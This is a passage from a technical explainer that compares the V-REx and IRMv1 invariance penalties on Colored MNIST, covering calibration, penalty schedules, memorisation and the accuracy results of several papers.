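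$$R_{\text{IRMv1}}(f) = \sum_{e} \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right],$$

where $f$ is now the entire network and its output is the logit. For cross-entropy with labels 0 and 1, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\, f(x)\,\big(\sigma(f(x)) - y\big) \,\big],$$

where σ is the logistic function. This is the average error in the predicted probability, with each example weighted by its logit.

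The squared gradient is a proxy for how much rescaling the logit would reduce the risk. For the colour-only model fitted to the pooled data, the logit has size 1.73. The risk is lowest at 1.39 in the 80% domain and at 2.20 in the 90% domain. Rescaling to those values would lower the risk by about 0.009 and 0.011 nats respectively, but no single scale is best for both domains.

### What the scale test misses

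The full IRM condition is closely related to calibration. A classifier is calibrated in a domain if 90% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 90% have label 1, and likewise for every other probability. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 90% chance of being ill. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals.

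A classifier calibrated in every training domain is provably invariant across those domains. Conversely, a single remapping of an invariant classifier's outputs calibrates it in every training domain without raising its squared error in any of them. In linear models with Gaussian features, a classifier calibrated in more than twice as many domains as there are spurious features must ignore all of those features, except for rare coincidences in the choice of domains.

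IRMv1 requires much less than this, only that one weighted average of the calibration errors is zero in each domain. Overconfidence on some images can therefore cancel underconfidence on others. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) attributes the problem to what the two conditions hold fixed. The full condition requires the label's probability at a given output to be the same function of that output in every domain. The scale condition requires only that the average of output times label equal the average of output times predicted probability. Both averages depend on how often each output occurs, which can vary between domains, so the condition doesn't require anything to stay the same across domains.

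Kamath and colleagues show that every predictor that passes the full test also passes the scale test, but some predictors pass only the scale test. In theory, this difference does no harm on the standard version of Colored MNIST. They reduce the dataset to two binary inputs, one for shape and one for colour, and use squared-error loss. When the scale test is enforced exactly, the best predictor is the same shape-only one that full IRM selects. Its test loss is 0.375, against 0.985 for ERM and 0.5 for predicting zero everywhere. The scale test fails at other noise levels, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a nearly optimal solution can still depend heavily on spurious features.

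Trained networks are partly calibrated. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the logit, with a separate curve for each domain. The curves were closer together for IRMv1 than for ERM, but they diverged at extreme logits, where there are few examples for estimating the difference. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports that raising λ improved calibration on the test domain of Colored MNIST, where ERM was poorly calibrated.

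### Both penalties on the same models

The colour-only model with logit $a$, whose two training risks differ by $0.1a$, gives the simplest comparison. In a domain with colour agreement $p$, the derivative with respect to scale is $a(\sigma(a) - p)$. The two penalties, before multiplication by β or λ, are therefore

$$\text{V-REx: } (0.05a)^2, \qquad \text{IRMv1: } a^2\big[(\sigma(a) - 0.8)^2 + (\sigma(a) - 0.9)^2\big].$$

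Expanding the squares shows how they are related:

$$\text{IRMv1} = 2\,(0.05a)^2 + 2a^2\,(\sigma(a) - 0.85)^2.$$

The first term is twice the V-REx penalty. The second depends on whether the model's confidence is right for the pooled data, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. At the pooled optimum the second term vanishes and the IRM and V-REx penalties differ only by a factor of two, but away from it they can behave quite differently.

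| Model | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only, fitted to pooled data | 0.0075 | 0.0150 |
| Colour and shape, fitted to pooled data | 0.0047 | 0.0067 |
| Shape only, calibrated (logit 1.10) | 0 | 0 |
| Shape only, overconfident (logit 3) | 0 | 0.74 |
| 50% for each label on every image | 0 | 0 |
| Shape only, calibrated, half the digits in one domain unreadable | 0.0011 | 0 |

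The overconfident model gives 95% probability to the label that matches the shape, although that label is correct only 75% of the time. It makes the same mistake in both domains, so its risks are equal and the V-REx penalty is zero. Its IRMv1 penalty is almost 50 times that of the colour-only model, even though the overconfident model ignores colour completely. V-REx training would still correct the overconfidence through the ordinary loss, because calibrating the model would lower its risk in each domain from 0.799 to 0.562.

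The last row reverses the pattern. Suppose that half the digits in one domain are too blurred to read, and that the model gives each label 50% on those images. Its probabilities are right in both domains, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. But the blurred domain has a higher risk, and V-REx penalises the difference. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx does not distinguish a domain that the model has fitted badly from one that is inherently noisy. IRMv1 allows domains to differ in difficulty as long as the model's probabilities are correct in each.

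IRMv1 also penalises miscalibration that is the same in every domain, while V-REx also penalises differences in difficulty between domains that are unrelated to a spurious feature. In the standard Colored MNIST, both training domains have equally difficult digits and equal label noise, so V-REx does not have this problem there.

### What each penalty costs to compute

IRMv1 needs the derivative of each domain's loss with respect to the scale $w$, whereas V-REx only reuses the average losses. Training then has to differentiate the square of that derivative, this time with respect to the network's parameters. In the neural-network library PyTorch, this requires recording the steps of the first differentiation so that they can be differentiated too.

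IRMv1 takes little more compute than V-REx, even though it involves differentiating twice. Because $w$ multiplies only the final output, the cross-entropy formula above gives the derivative with respect to $w$ directly from the logits and labels, so the penalty can be treated as one more loss on the same outputs.

Small batches inflate the IRMv1 penalty, because the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average by exactly the variance of the estimate. For the colour-only model at the pooled optimum, 128 images per domain would give an average penalty of 0.021 instead of 0.015. With 25,000 images per domain, the excess would be only about 0.00003.

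Arjovsky and colleagues remove this bias by computing the derivative on two separate batches and multiplying the results. Their sample program splits the even-numbered examples from the odd-numbered ones. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product is correct on average. A single estimate can still be negative if the two derivatives have opposite signs, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) notes that the IRM penalty can be negative in practice.

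Sampling noise also makes the domain risks look more different than they are, so V-REx has a milder form of the same bias. In the same example, estimating the risks from 128 images per domain would raise its average penalty from 0.0075 to 0.0090. Multiplying the risk gaps measured on two separate halves of the images would remove this bias too.

A model with a small IRMv1 penalty can still generalise poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* found that, on a benchmark of photographs from four collections, a model could overfit the penalty, making it very small without reaching good accuracy on the unseen collection. Models trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, had a much higher penalty than ERM models but similar accuracy. The size of the penalty is therefore unreliable for comparing models trained in different ways.

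### How the penalties act as they get stronger

Wang, He and Cui's theory, which predicted gradual shrinkage under V-REx, predicts a more erratic response under IRMv1. It borrows from Lev Landau's account of phase transitions, which describes how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it warms up. Landau wrote the magnet's energy as a sum of powers of its magnetisation and worked out the magnet's behaviour from the first few terms. In their theory, a feature's influence replaces magnetisation and the penalty weight replaces temperature.

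The model has a single feature $X$ and predicts a label $Y$ of −1 or 1 by $bX$, where the influence $b$ is the product of two trained weights. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk in domain $e$ is

$$R_e(b) = L_e - c_e b + \tfrac{1}{2} q_e b^2.$$

Here $L_e$ is the risk without the feature, $c_e$ is the average of $XY$, and $q_e$ is the average of $X^2$. The derivative with respect to scale is $-c_e b + q_e b^2$. Squaring it and averaging over the domains, which a bar denotes, gives the IRMv1 penalty:

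$$\text{IRMv1: } \; \overline{c^2}\, b^2 - 2\,\overline{cq}\, b^3 + \overline{q^2}\, b^4.$$

If $L_e$ is the same in every domain, the variance of the risks is

$$\text{V-REx: } \; \mathrm{Var}(c)\, b^2 - \mathrm{Cov}(c,q)\, b^3 + \tfrac{1}{4}\mathrm{Var}(q)\, b^4.$$

The lowest-order term in both expressions is in $b^2$, which is the fourth power of the underlying weights. Wang, He and Cui show that a penalty can completely remove a feature at finite strength only if it has a term in the second power of the weights. Matching the average features across domains supplies such a term. Penalties that start at the fourth power only shrink a feature the model has learned.

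The important difference is that V-REx's coefficients are variances and covariances between domains, which are zero for a feature that behaves identically in every domain, while IRMv1's are plain averages, which remain even if the domains are identical.

Colour on Colored MNIST fits this model if the two colours are coded as −1 and 1. Then $q_e$ is 1 in both domains, while $c_e$ is 0.6 in the 80% domain and 0.8 in the 90% domain. The penalties become

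$$\text{V-REx: } 0.01\,b^2, \qquad \text{IRMv1: } 0.01\,b^2 + b^2(b - 0.7)^2.$$

As before, the two penalties share a term for the difference between domains, and IRMv1 has an extra term for miscalibration. The extra term is zero at $b = 0$ and at the pooled optimum of $b = 0.7$, with a peak between them, so a model that relies on colour would have to become badly calibrated on its way to ignoring colour. The IRMv1 penalty for the colour-only model also has a peak under cross-entropy. As the logit shrinks, the penalty rises from a local minimum of 0.014 at a logit of about 1.65 to 0.036 near a logit of 0.8, then falls to zero.

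Suppose that colour has no influence at the start of training, and that training follows the gradient of the average risk plus the penalty. Under V-REx, the final influence of colour is $0.7/(1 + 0.02\beta)$, which falls smoothly as β grows. Under IRMv1, it stays close to 0.7 until λ reaches about 7.7, then drops abruptly to about 0.18 because training gets stuck on the near side of the hump.

The influence of a stable feature can get stuck in the same way. For shape, $c_e$ is 0.5 in both domains, so the V-REx penalty is zero whatever the influence $b$. The IRMv1 penalty is $b^2(b - 0.5)^2$. Once λ exceeds 16, training from zero stops at an influence of at most 0.125, a quarter of the correct value. These calculations treat each feature on its own, whereas a network learns both together, so the thresholds are of little use for choosing λ for a real network.

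For IRMv1, Wang, He and Cui predict paths that can reverse direction and drop sharply at large penalty strengths, which they trace to the negative $b^3$ term. They tested this on artificial data with one stable feature, one spurious feature and four noise features. The prediction held in the two-weight model and broadly held in small neural networks, although the changes occurred at different strengths in different networks. Under cross-entropy, the expansion has the same leading form but is accurate only while the feature's influence is small.

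### Tests on handwritten digits

The same researchers also tested on MNIST, replacing colour with a bright patch in the corner of the image. The labels have the usual 25% noise. The patch predicts the label well in all four training domains, with slightly different strength in each, but its correlation with the label is reversed at test. The network has two hidden layers of 390 units.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with label 1 above a random image with label 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while perfect digit recognition gives about 0.75 on the noisy labels and 1 on the labels before noise. They also measured how much the score changes when the patch is switched on or off, relative to the unpenalised model. The table gives averages over five runs.

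| Digits in the training domains | Method | Response to patch | AUC for the digit, noise-free labels | AUC at test, patch reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images in each | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same images in each | V-REx, β = 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Different images in each | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different images in each | V-REx, β = 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |

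When all four domains contained the same digit images and the same label errors, V-REx removed nearly all the influence of the patch and kept almost all of the digit recognition. Wang, He and Cui give no comparable averages for IRMv1, but they report that digit recognition worsened earlier as the penalty grew. This is the expected effect of a penalty that also acts on stable features, but the support is only qualitative because the two penalties' strengths are on different scales.

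The second, more realistic setting uses different images in each domain, matched for digit and general appearance. V-REx still cut the response to the patch by 91%, but its test AUC was barely above chance on average and ranged from 0.505 to 0.637 across runs. The model's response to the digits also shrank, so even a weak response to the patch could change which image scored higher. For IRMv1, the researchers ended the curve at the first penalty strength where the digit AUC fell to 0.55 or below. They did not need this cut-off for V-REx.

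Each domain also had only a quarter as many training images in the second setting, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of different digits from that of less data. The expansion suggests one way different digits could hurt V-REx. If the risk without the patch, $L_e$, varies between domains, the variance gains the term $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, c)\,b$. When the patch is more informative in the domains with harder digits, this term is negative for positive $b$. The penalty then encourages the model to use the patch, because doing so lowers the risk most where it is highest and brings the domains' risks closer together.

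## What accuracy do REx and IRM reach on Colored MNIST?

On the standard version of Colored MNIST, V-REx and IRMv1 both reach between 65% and 69% test accuracy. ERM gets less than 20%, and no predictor that ignores colour can exceed 75%.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* was the first paper to compare REx with IRM. Krueger and colleagues used the network and all the hyperparameters from the IRM paper and changed only the penalty. Ramé and colleagues later repeated the experiment while testing their own penalty. More recently, Bai and colleagues compared the two methods using linear classifiers on fixed CLIP features, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with the others. The table gives accuracies in percent.

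| Setup | Method | Training | Test | Tuned on test data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 | Probably |
| Original | IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 | Probably |
| Original | MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 | Probably |
| Original | Group DRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 | Unclear |
| Original | ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 | Unclear |
| Original | ERM, grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 | Unclear |
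| Rerun | V-REx | 71.7 ± 1.5 | 67.2 ± 1.5 | Probably |
| Rerun | IRMv1 | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 65.6 ± 1.8 | Probably |
| CLIP features | V-REx | – | 54.8 ± 3.5 | No |
| CLIP features | IRMv1 | – | 59.9 ± 2.7 | No |

Krueger and colleagues note in their table's caption that some of its results came from tuning on the test set. This probably applies to the last column's scores for V-REx, MM-REx and IRMv1, because all three use the settings chosen for IRM, and to the rerun as well. Tuning on test data makes the scores too optimistic as a guide to performance in a new domain. Results are much less favourable on the DomainBed benchmark, which has stricter rules for tuning.

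Compared with ERM, all three penalties lower training accuracy by about 16 points and raise test accuracy by about 50 points. These differences are far larger than any uncertainty in the figures and much larger than the differences among the three penalties.

### Is the V-REx lead more than noise?

V-REx is 1.8 percentage points more accurate than IRMv1 in the original comparison, but Krueger and colleagues describe the methods' performance as similar.

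A closer comparison depends on what the ± figures mean. For IRMv1, ERM and the grayscale model, they are standard deviations over ten runs. Krueger and colleagues evidently copied those three rows from Arjovsky and colleagues, whose table matches to the last decimal. For V-REx, MM-REx and group DRO, they don't define the ± or give the number of runs in the table or its caption. Elsewhere in the paper, they report standard errors over three trials for altered versions of Colored MNIST, and averages over ten runs for photographs and drawings. The undefined figures could therefore be standard deviations over ten runs or standard errors over three.

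If the uncertainty reported for V-REx is also a standard deviation over ten runs, its 1.8-point lead over IRM has a standard error of about 0.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 3.6. If it is a standard error, the standard error of the lead rises to 1.2 points and the interval clearly includes zero. V-REx's lead over MM-REx depends even more on the definition, since it is nearly five standard errors in the first case and only one and a half in the second.

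The rerun is a better test because Ramé and colleagues trained every method themselves and state that the ± is a standard deviation over ten runs. V-REx was again ahead, this time by 1.6 points (standard error 0.7), so the 95% confidence interval barely excludes zero.

The rerun also shows that comparing figures from different papers is risky. ERM scored 14.0% at test, against 17.1% in the original. That gap is about ten standard errors, so something other than the random seeds must have differed, perhaps the software or the ERM settings. The gap is also larger than the difference between V-REx and IRMv1. Krueger and colleagues compared their own V-REx runs with IRMv1 figures copied from another paper, so a similar discrepancy could account for V-REx's lead.

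V-REx did better in both comparisons, so it likely has a small advantage under these particular settings. The comparisons are weak evidence about other settings. For instance, the penalty weight came from a search for the best IRM results, and the same weight does not give an equally strong penalty in both methods. This might favour IRMv1, and neither comparison tuned the methods separately. Both teams report separately tuned results elsewhere, but on altered versions of the dataset or under DomainBed's different rules.

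### Why a higher test score is not always better

Fishr, the penalty that Ramé and colleagues were testing, is a useful check on how to read these accuracies. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights for each training image, takes the variance of these gradients within each domain, and penalises differences in that variance between domains.

Fishr is related to REx. For the output layer's bias, the gradient on one image is the error in the predicted probability, and Ramé and colleagues show that matching the variance of this gradient across the two domains amounts to matching their mean squared errors. The other weights add further conditions. In their experiment, the difference in cross-entropy risk between the training domains was about 0.1 nats for ERM and about 0.002 for Fishr, although Fishr does not penalise that difference directly.

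Fishr reached 69.6% in training and 71.2% at test when applied to the whole network. When applied only to the layers that extract features, it reached 73.8% at test, above the grayscale model's 73.0%, but only 65.6% in training and 70.0% on gray test digits. A network that had merely learned to ignore colour should not score 8 points higher when the colours are reversed.

These networks probably used colour backwards, at least to some extent, which raises test accuracy and lowers training accuracy. Krueger and colleagues had already seen such runs in a hyperparameter search, and they counted a run as unsatisfactory if its test accuracy exceeded its training accuracy. The 75% ceiling on test accuracy therefore holds only for models that ignore colour, and a good result on this benchmark requires training and test accuracy to be both high and close together.

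### Why the networks fall short of the grayscale model

In the original comparison, V-REx's test accuracy is 4.3 points below the grayscale model's, and IRMv1's is 6.1 points below. A network could lose those points by still using colour on some images or by recognising the digits less accurately.

A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose that a network follows colour on a share $r$ of the images and follows shape on the rest, where its accuracy is $s$. Colour is right on 85% of training images and 10% of test images, so

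$$A_{\text{train}} = (1-r)\,s + 0.85\,r, \qquad A_{\text{test}} = (1-r)\,s + 0.10\,r.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $r = (A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}})/0.75$. For V-REx, $r$ is 3.7% and $s$ is 71.0%. For IRMv1, $r$ is 5.2% and $s$ is 70.0%. On these figures, about half of the shortfall for both methods comes from colour and half from misread digits. MM-REx classifies by shape as well as V-REx, with an $s$ of 71.2%, but it classifies 8.4% of images by colour, so it has the highest training accuracy of the three and the lowest test accuracy.

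These values of $r$ are probably a little too high, because memorising some of the training images also raises a network's training accuracy. The grayscale model can't use colour, but it still scores half a point higher in training than at test.

The gray test images in Ramé and colleagues' rerun measure digit reading more directly. V-REx networks scored 68.6% on them and IRMv1 networks 66.1%, which means they classified about 87% and 82% of the digits correctly, compared with 92% for ERM. Networks trained with either penalty were therefore worse at reading digits than networks trained without one.

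By this measure, misread digits explain most of the shortfall, since both methods did nearly as well on reversed colours as on gray images. But gray images are unfamiliar to a network trained on red and green ones, so the test may understate how well the networks read coloured digits. The ranking of the two methods fits the form of their penalties, because IRMv1 can also suppress a stable feature such as shape, but a single group of settings is weak evidence for that explanation.

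The other loss of accuracy comes from IRMv1's remaining use of colour. The evidence is Arjovsky and colleagues' plot of label probability against logit, where the IRMv1 curves for the different domains diverge at extreme logits. Misreading digits would bring the label probabilities closer to 50%, but it would not separate the curves, because digits are equally hard to read in every domain. The logit must therefore contain information about colour where the curves separate.

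Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that the cause is the small number of images with extreme logits. Some arithmetic supports this. When shape and colour both point to label 1, the label is 1 in 92.3% of cases in the 80% domain, 96.4% in the 90% domain and 25% at test. The two training domains differ by only 4 points, while the test domain differs from both by about 70. A 4-point difference is easy to measure over the thousands of training images where the cues agree. In a group of only 100 such images per domain, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points, so a penalty could hardly distinguish the difference from noise. This problem would affect any method that compares the training domains, including V-REx.

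The shape of the curves suggests another cause, specific to IRMv1. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a linear classifier cannot always reproduce the relation between logit and label, and suggest that a penalty covering nonlinear classifiers could be useful.

### A comparison on pretrained features

Bai and colleagues found the reverse order, with IRMv1 reaching 59.9% test accuracy and V-REx 54.8%. Both figures are averages over ten runs, and the 5-point difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be random variation between runs.

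The researchers call their version of the dataset ColoredMNIST-INV. It uses the standard colours, label noise and training-set sizes. They train only the linear classifier on top of the CLIP features, so the penalties can change how the model weighs those features but not the features themselves.

Bai and colleagues also tuned each method separately instead of reusing the settings chosen for IRM. They searched penalty weights from 10 to 10,000 for V-REx and from 100 to 100,000 for IRMv1, along with learning rates and weight decay. They ran each candidate three times, ran the best three twice more, and then trained the best of those ten times with new random seeds.

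The researchers chose the settings using 10,000 held-out digits and no test images. They coloured these digits to create three domains, in which colour agreed with the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and picked the settings with the best accuracy in the worst domain. The 70% domain gives some information that the training data lack, because colour is less reliable there than in any training domain.

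It may still not be enough to favour a model that ignores colour. A classifier that used only colour would score 70% in that domain, about the same as the best shape-based classifiers in this study. A classifier that used both cues could score higher than either, so the procedure could well have chosen settings that left some reliance on colour. That would help explain why both methods scored well below 68%, though not why IRMv1 did better than V-REx. The two methods also differed in the range of penalty weights available and in when the penalty started, which was after 100 training updates for V-REx and 190 for IRMv1. The experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of either difference.

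Classifiers can reach much higher accuracy on CLIP features if the main differences due to colour are removed first. Bai and colleagues' method, GRIT, uses 256 pairs of images that show the same digit in red and in green. It finds the main directions in which the features of each pair differ, removes those directions from all the features, and then trains a classifier with any of the usual methods. With this step, IRMv1 rose to 70.3% and V-REx to 68.2%. Even ERM rose from 17.0% to 67.9%, well above what either penalty achieved without the pairs.

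The features therefore contain enough information about shape for at least 70% accuracy, which is 10 to 15 points more than the two penalties reached on their own. But whoever makes the pairs must already know that colour should not affect the answer, while REx and IRM have to infer this.

### Learning without domain labels

REx and IRM require less information than that, but they do require a domain label for each training image. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) drops this requirement and assumes only that the data are in the order they were collected. The method looks for features that make the sequence appear to come from a single unchanging distribution while still allowing accurate predictions.

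The judge of whether the sequence appears unchanging is a statistical detector of distribution shift:

1. For each new example, the detector measures the distance from its features to those of the most similar example so far. For shifts like the one in Colored MNIST, it compares only examples with the same label.
2. It ranks that distance among the distances for the earlier examples. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
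3. It places a running bet against the ranks being evenly spread. The winnings stay small if the distribution is stable and can grow quickly if it shifts.

Training adds a smoothed version of the winnings to the ordinary loss. If the images of the 80% domain came before those of the 90% domain, the share of label-1 images coloured red would rise from 80% to 90% partway through the sequence. Features that encode colour could reveal that change, but features that encode only shape would not.

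This approach compares the features that accompany a given label, whereas IRM compares the labels that accompany given features. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this approach could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the mix of digits and the frequency of each label are the same in every domain. It would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains, even if every digit kept the same relation to its label.

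## How much do the results depend on penalty timing and model selection?

V-REx and IRMv1 reach 65% to 69% test accuracy on Colored MNIST only if the penalty becomes strong at the right stage of training. Increasing it too early can lower accuracy by 15 points, far more than the difference between the two methods. Good settings are hard to find without test data, because models that rely on colour score higher on the training domains.

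### The standard schedule

The code that Arjovsky and colleagues released for Colored MNIST trains for 501 steps. The penalty weight is 1 for the first 190 steps and about 91,000 for the rest. Every step uses all 50,000 training images, so each step is one epoch. Krueger and colleagues used the same schedule for REx.

At a weight of 1, the penalty hardly matters, because for the colour-only model fitted to the pooled data, the IRMv1 penalty is 0.015, while the two training risks add up to 0.845 nats. At a weight of 91,000, the same penalty contributes about 1,370. Training is therefore close to ERM for the first 190 steps, and then mostly shrinks the penalty. When the weight increases, the program divides the whole loss by the new weight to keep the gradients manageable.

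In an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues call penalty timing critically important for both methods. They got the best results by raising the penalty weight after about 100 epochs. An exponential schedule did significantly worse but still exceeded 50% accuracy.

They suggest that in successful training, the network first learns features that predict the label, and the penalty then selects the stable ones. Their plots of ordinary training fit the first stage. Within a few epochs, the network reached 85% accuracy in training and 15% at test, as expected if it relied on colour. Its accuracy on gray images kept rising after that, so it was still learning to recognise digits.

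### Why an early penalty stops learning

A model that gives each label a 50% probability on every image has zero penalty under both REx and IRM. An untrained network starts close to that output, and a strong penalty can keep it there.

IRMv1 can hold back even a stable feature such as shape, and at the standard weight it does so almost completely. Suppose a model assigns a small logit $a$ to the label that matches the shape. Compared with random guessing, the objective changes by approximately

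$$-\frac{a}{2} + \frac{\lambda a^2}{8}.$$

The first term is the drop in the two training risks, and the second is the penalty. The sum is lowest at $a = 2/\lambda$. With a λ of 91,000, training from zero would stall at a logit of about 0.00002, whereas the correct value is 1.10.

In the idealised model, V-REx does not penalise a classifier that uses only shape, but in practice sampling noise creates a penalty. With 25,000 images per domain, the classifier's risks in the two domains typically differ by about 0.004 nats by chance. At a penalty weight of 91,000, this difference adds about 0.4 nats to the loss, more than the 0.26 nats the classifier gains over random guessing. A trained network could remove the difference by using colour very slightly. An untrained network has no separate shape and colour features to balance, so the easiest way to lower the penalty is probably to shrink its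 whole output.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine methods on Colored MNIST, including IRMv1 and V-REx. When training started from random weights, all nine failed at each of five penalty strengths. IRMv1 reached 54.0% accuracy and V-REx 53.1%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When ERM training came first, the two methods reached 68.9% and 69.3%. The researchers chose the penalty weight and stopping point using test accuracy, so a poor choice of either is unlikely to explain the failures.

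The length of the ERM period also mattered. In experiments with up to 250 epochs of ERM, too many could reduce performance by more than 20%.

### Why a late penalty has nothing to act on

A large network can eventually memorise its training images, including those with flipped labels or misleading colours. The training losses in both domains are then close to zero, and so is the difference between them. Krueger and colleagues found that training with ERM alone for long enough drove both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties towards zero.

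Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that a network can satisfy both penalties completely by memorising its training data. If its risk is zero in every training domain, the variance of those risks is zero, and so is the IRMv1 derivative, because no rescaling can reduce the risk further. Neither objective can be negative, so the network minimises both, even if it follows colour on every new image. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero in practice, but near-zero risks still have near-zero variance, at most ε² if no training risk exceeds ε.

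Lin and colleagues measured reliance on colour by swapping the colour of each test image and counting how often the predicted label changed. They trained ERM networks on 10,000 or 20,000 images and tracked the V-REx penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the networks learned colour, then fell towards zero as they memorised the data. At the end of training, swapping the colour still changed 60% to 70% of predictions. The penalty vanished sooner in larger networks and with fewer training images.

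The best time for the switch is therefore after the network has learned useful features and before it memorises much. Krueger and colleagues propose finding this point without test images, by comparing training accuracy with accuracy on held-out images that have the same 85% colour agreement as the pooled training data. A widening gap indicates memorisation, and raising the penalty weight when the gap began to widen gave the best test accuracy. However, they derived this rule from the same Colored MNIST runs that support it, and they say it needs testing on another task.

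### Less data and larger networks

Memorisation becomes a bigger problem as the training set shrinks. Lin and colleagues trained fully connected networks for 1,500 steps and applied a penalty weight of 10,000 from step 200. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. BIRM is their method, and the last column is for a model trained without the colour cue.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | BIRM | No colour cue |
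|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 20,000 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

Even with 2,500 images per domain, the 10-point difference in colour agreement between domains is about ten times its standard error, so a lack of information about colour can't explain the decline. The digits also remain learnable, since the model without the colour cue still scores 64%.

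With 10,000 images, IRMv1 reached 86.4% training accuracy, which suggests memorisation, because no model that ignores colour can exceed 75% on average without memorising. Widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units had a similar effect, reducing V-REx's test accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4% with the same number of images.

The usual remedies for overfitting helped only partly. With 10,000 images, making weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) ten times stronger raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 35.6% to 49.8%, and early stopping added about one more point. Increasing weight decay another tenfold left both training and test accuracy near 50%, so the network had learned almost nothing.

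BIRM replaces IRMv1's single fixed output scale with a probability distribution over scales. It estimates one distribution from all the data and another from each domain, then penalises how much better each domain's own distribution fits that domain's data than the shared one does. With 20,000 images, replacing the distributions with single values cut test accuracy from 67.0% to 57.3%, about the same as IRMv1, so the distributions account for most of the improvement. Training BIRM took 1.5 times as long as training IRMv1.

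### Can the penalties resist memorisation?

A model that has fully memorised its training data satisfies both penalties, but the penalties may still make memorisation harder to reach. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) examined this by calculating how each penalty changes the gradient during training.

For a single image with logit $f$ and label $y$, they show that IRMv1 multiplies the ordinary gradient by

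$$1 + 2\lambda f\,\big[\sigma(f) + f\,\sigma(f)(1-\sigma(f)) - y\big].$$

For an image with label 1 and a large λ, this factor becomes negative at a logit of about $1/\lambda$ and stays negative until about 1.28, where the predicted probability is 78%. In that range, training pushes the model away from the given label. Beyond 1.28 the factor is positive again, so training no longer discourages the model from becoming more confident. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can move the model through this range.

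The calculation treats each image as if it had its own penalty. The real penalty squares an average over the whole domain, so errors on different images can cancel and the barrier for any one image is less definite.

V-REx penalises the variance of risk across whole domains. Memorising an image lowers the risk only in that image's domain, and once that risk falls far enough below the average across domains, training raises it again and starts to undo the memorisation. This protection depends on the network memorising one domain faster than the other. Colored MNIST has the same label noise in both training domains, so a network could memorise both at a similar pace and keep their risks nearly equal.

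Qiao and Low then trained small convolutional networks for 5,000 steps and looked at the training images with flipped labels. With 25% label noise, ERM networks reproduced the flipped label on 74.5% of these images, V-REx networks on 41.2% and IRMv1 networks on 26.8%. These figures probably overstate memorisation, because the colour in the standard dataset depends on the flipped label. A model that used only colour would score 85% on this measure without memorising anything.

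Qiao and Low found that even in longer runs of 20,000 steps, IRMv1 and V-REx did not severely memorise the flipped labels, whereas ERM and group DRO did. So a strong penalty applied in time can delay memorisation for a long time. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' results at 50,000 images, where V-REx still scored 69.1% after 1,300 steps with the penalty on.

### Starting from better features

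A network that already ignores colour can still start using it when trained with these penalties, so the difficulty is not only in finding a good solution. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou trained a network on images without the colour cue, then switched to the coloured images and applied six methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx, at the largest penalty weight in their search. Test accuracy fell as training continued because the networks gradually began to rely on colour.

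Two explanations have been proposed for the drift. The penalties may allow solutions that use colour, or they may be too weak to enforce the intended constraint. A third possibility is that the model memorised individual training images. In the idealised model, a large V-REx penalty leaves colour with almost no influence, so if the penalty weight was near 91,000, most of the drift probably came from memorisation.

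Their remedy, called Bonsai, builds a varied set of features before applying any penalty:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, and sort the training images into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model to minimise the larger of the two groups' risks. On Colored MNIST, the first model follows colour, so its errors are mostly images with a misleading colour. The new model has to use shape to do well on both groups.
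3. Repeat if necessary, adding the new model's correct and incorrect groups to the collection.
4. Train one network to reproduce the predictions of all these models, so that its features include both colour and shape.

Constructing Bonsai features needs no colour labels, because the first model's mistakes show which images are misleading. Starting from these features, V-REx reached 70.3% accuracy and IRMv1 66.5%. With the features frozen and only the final classifier trained, both methods scored 69.9%.

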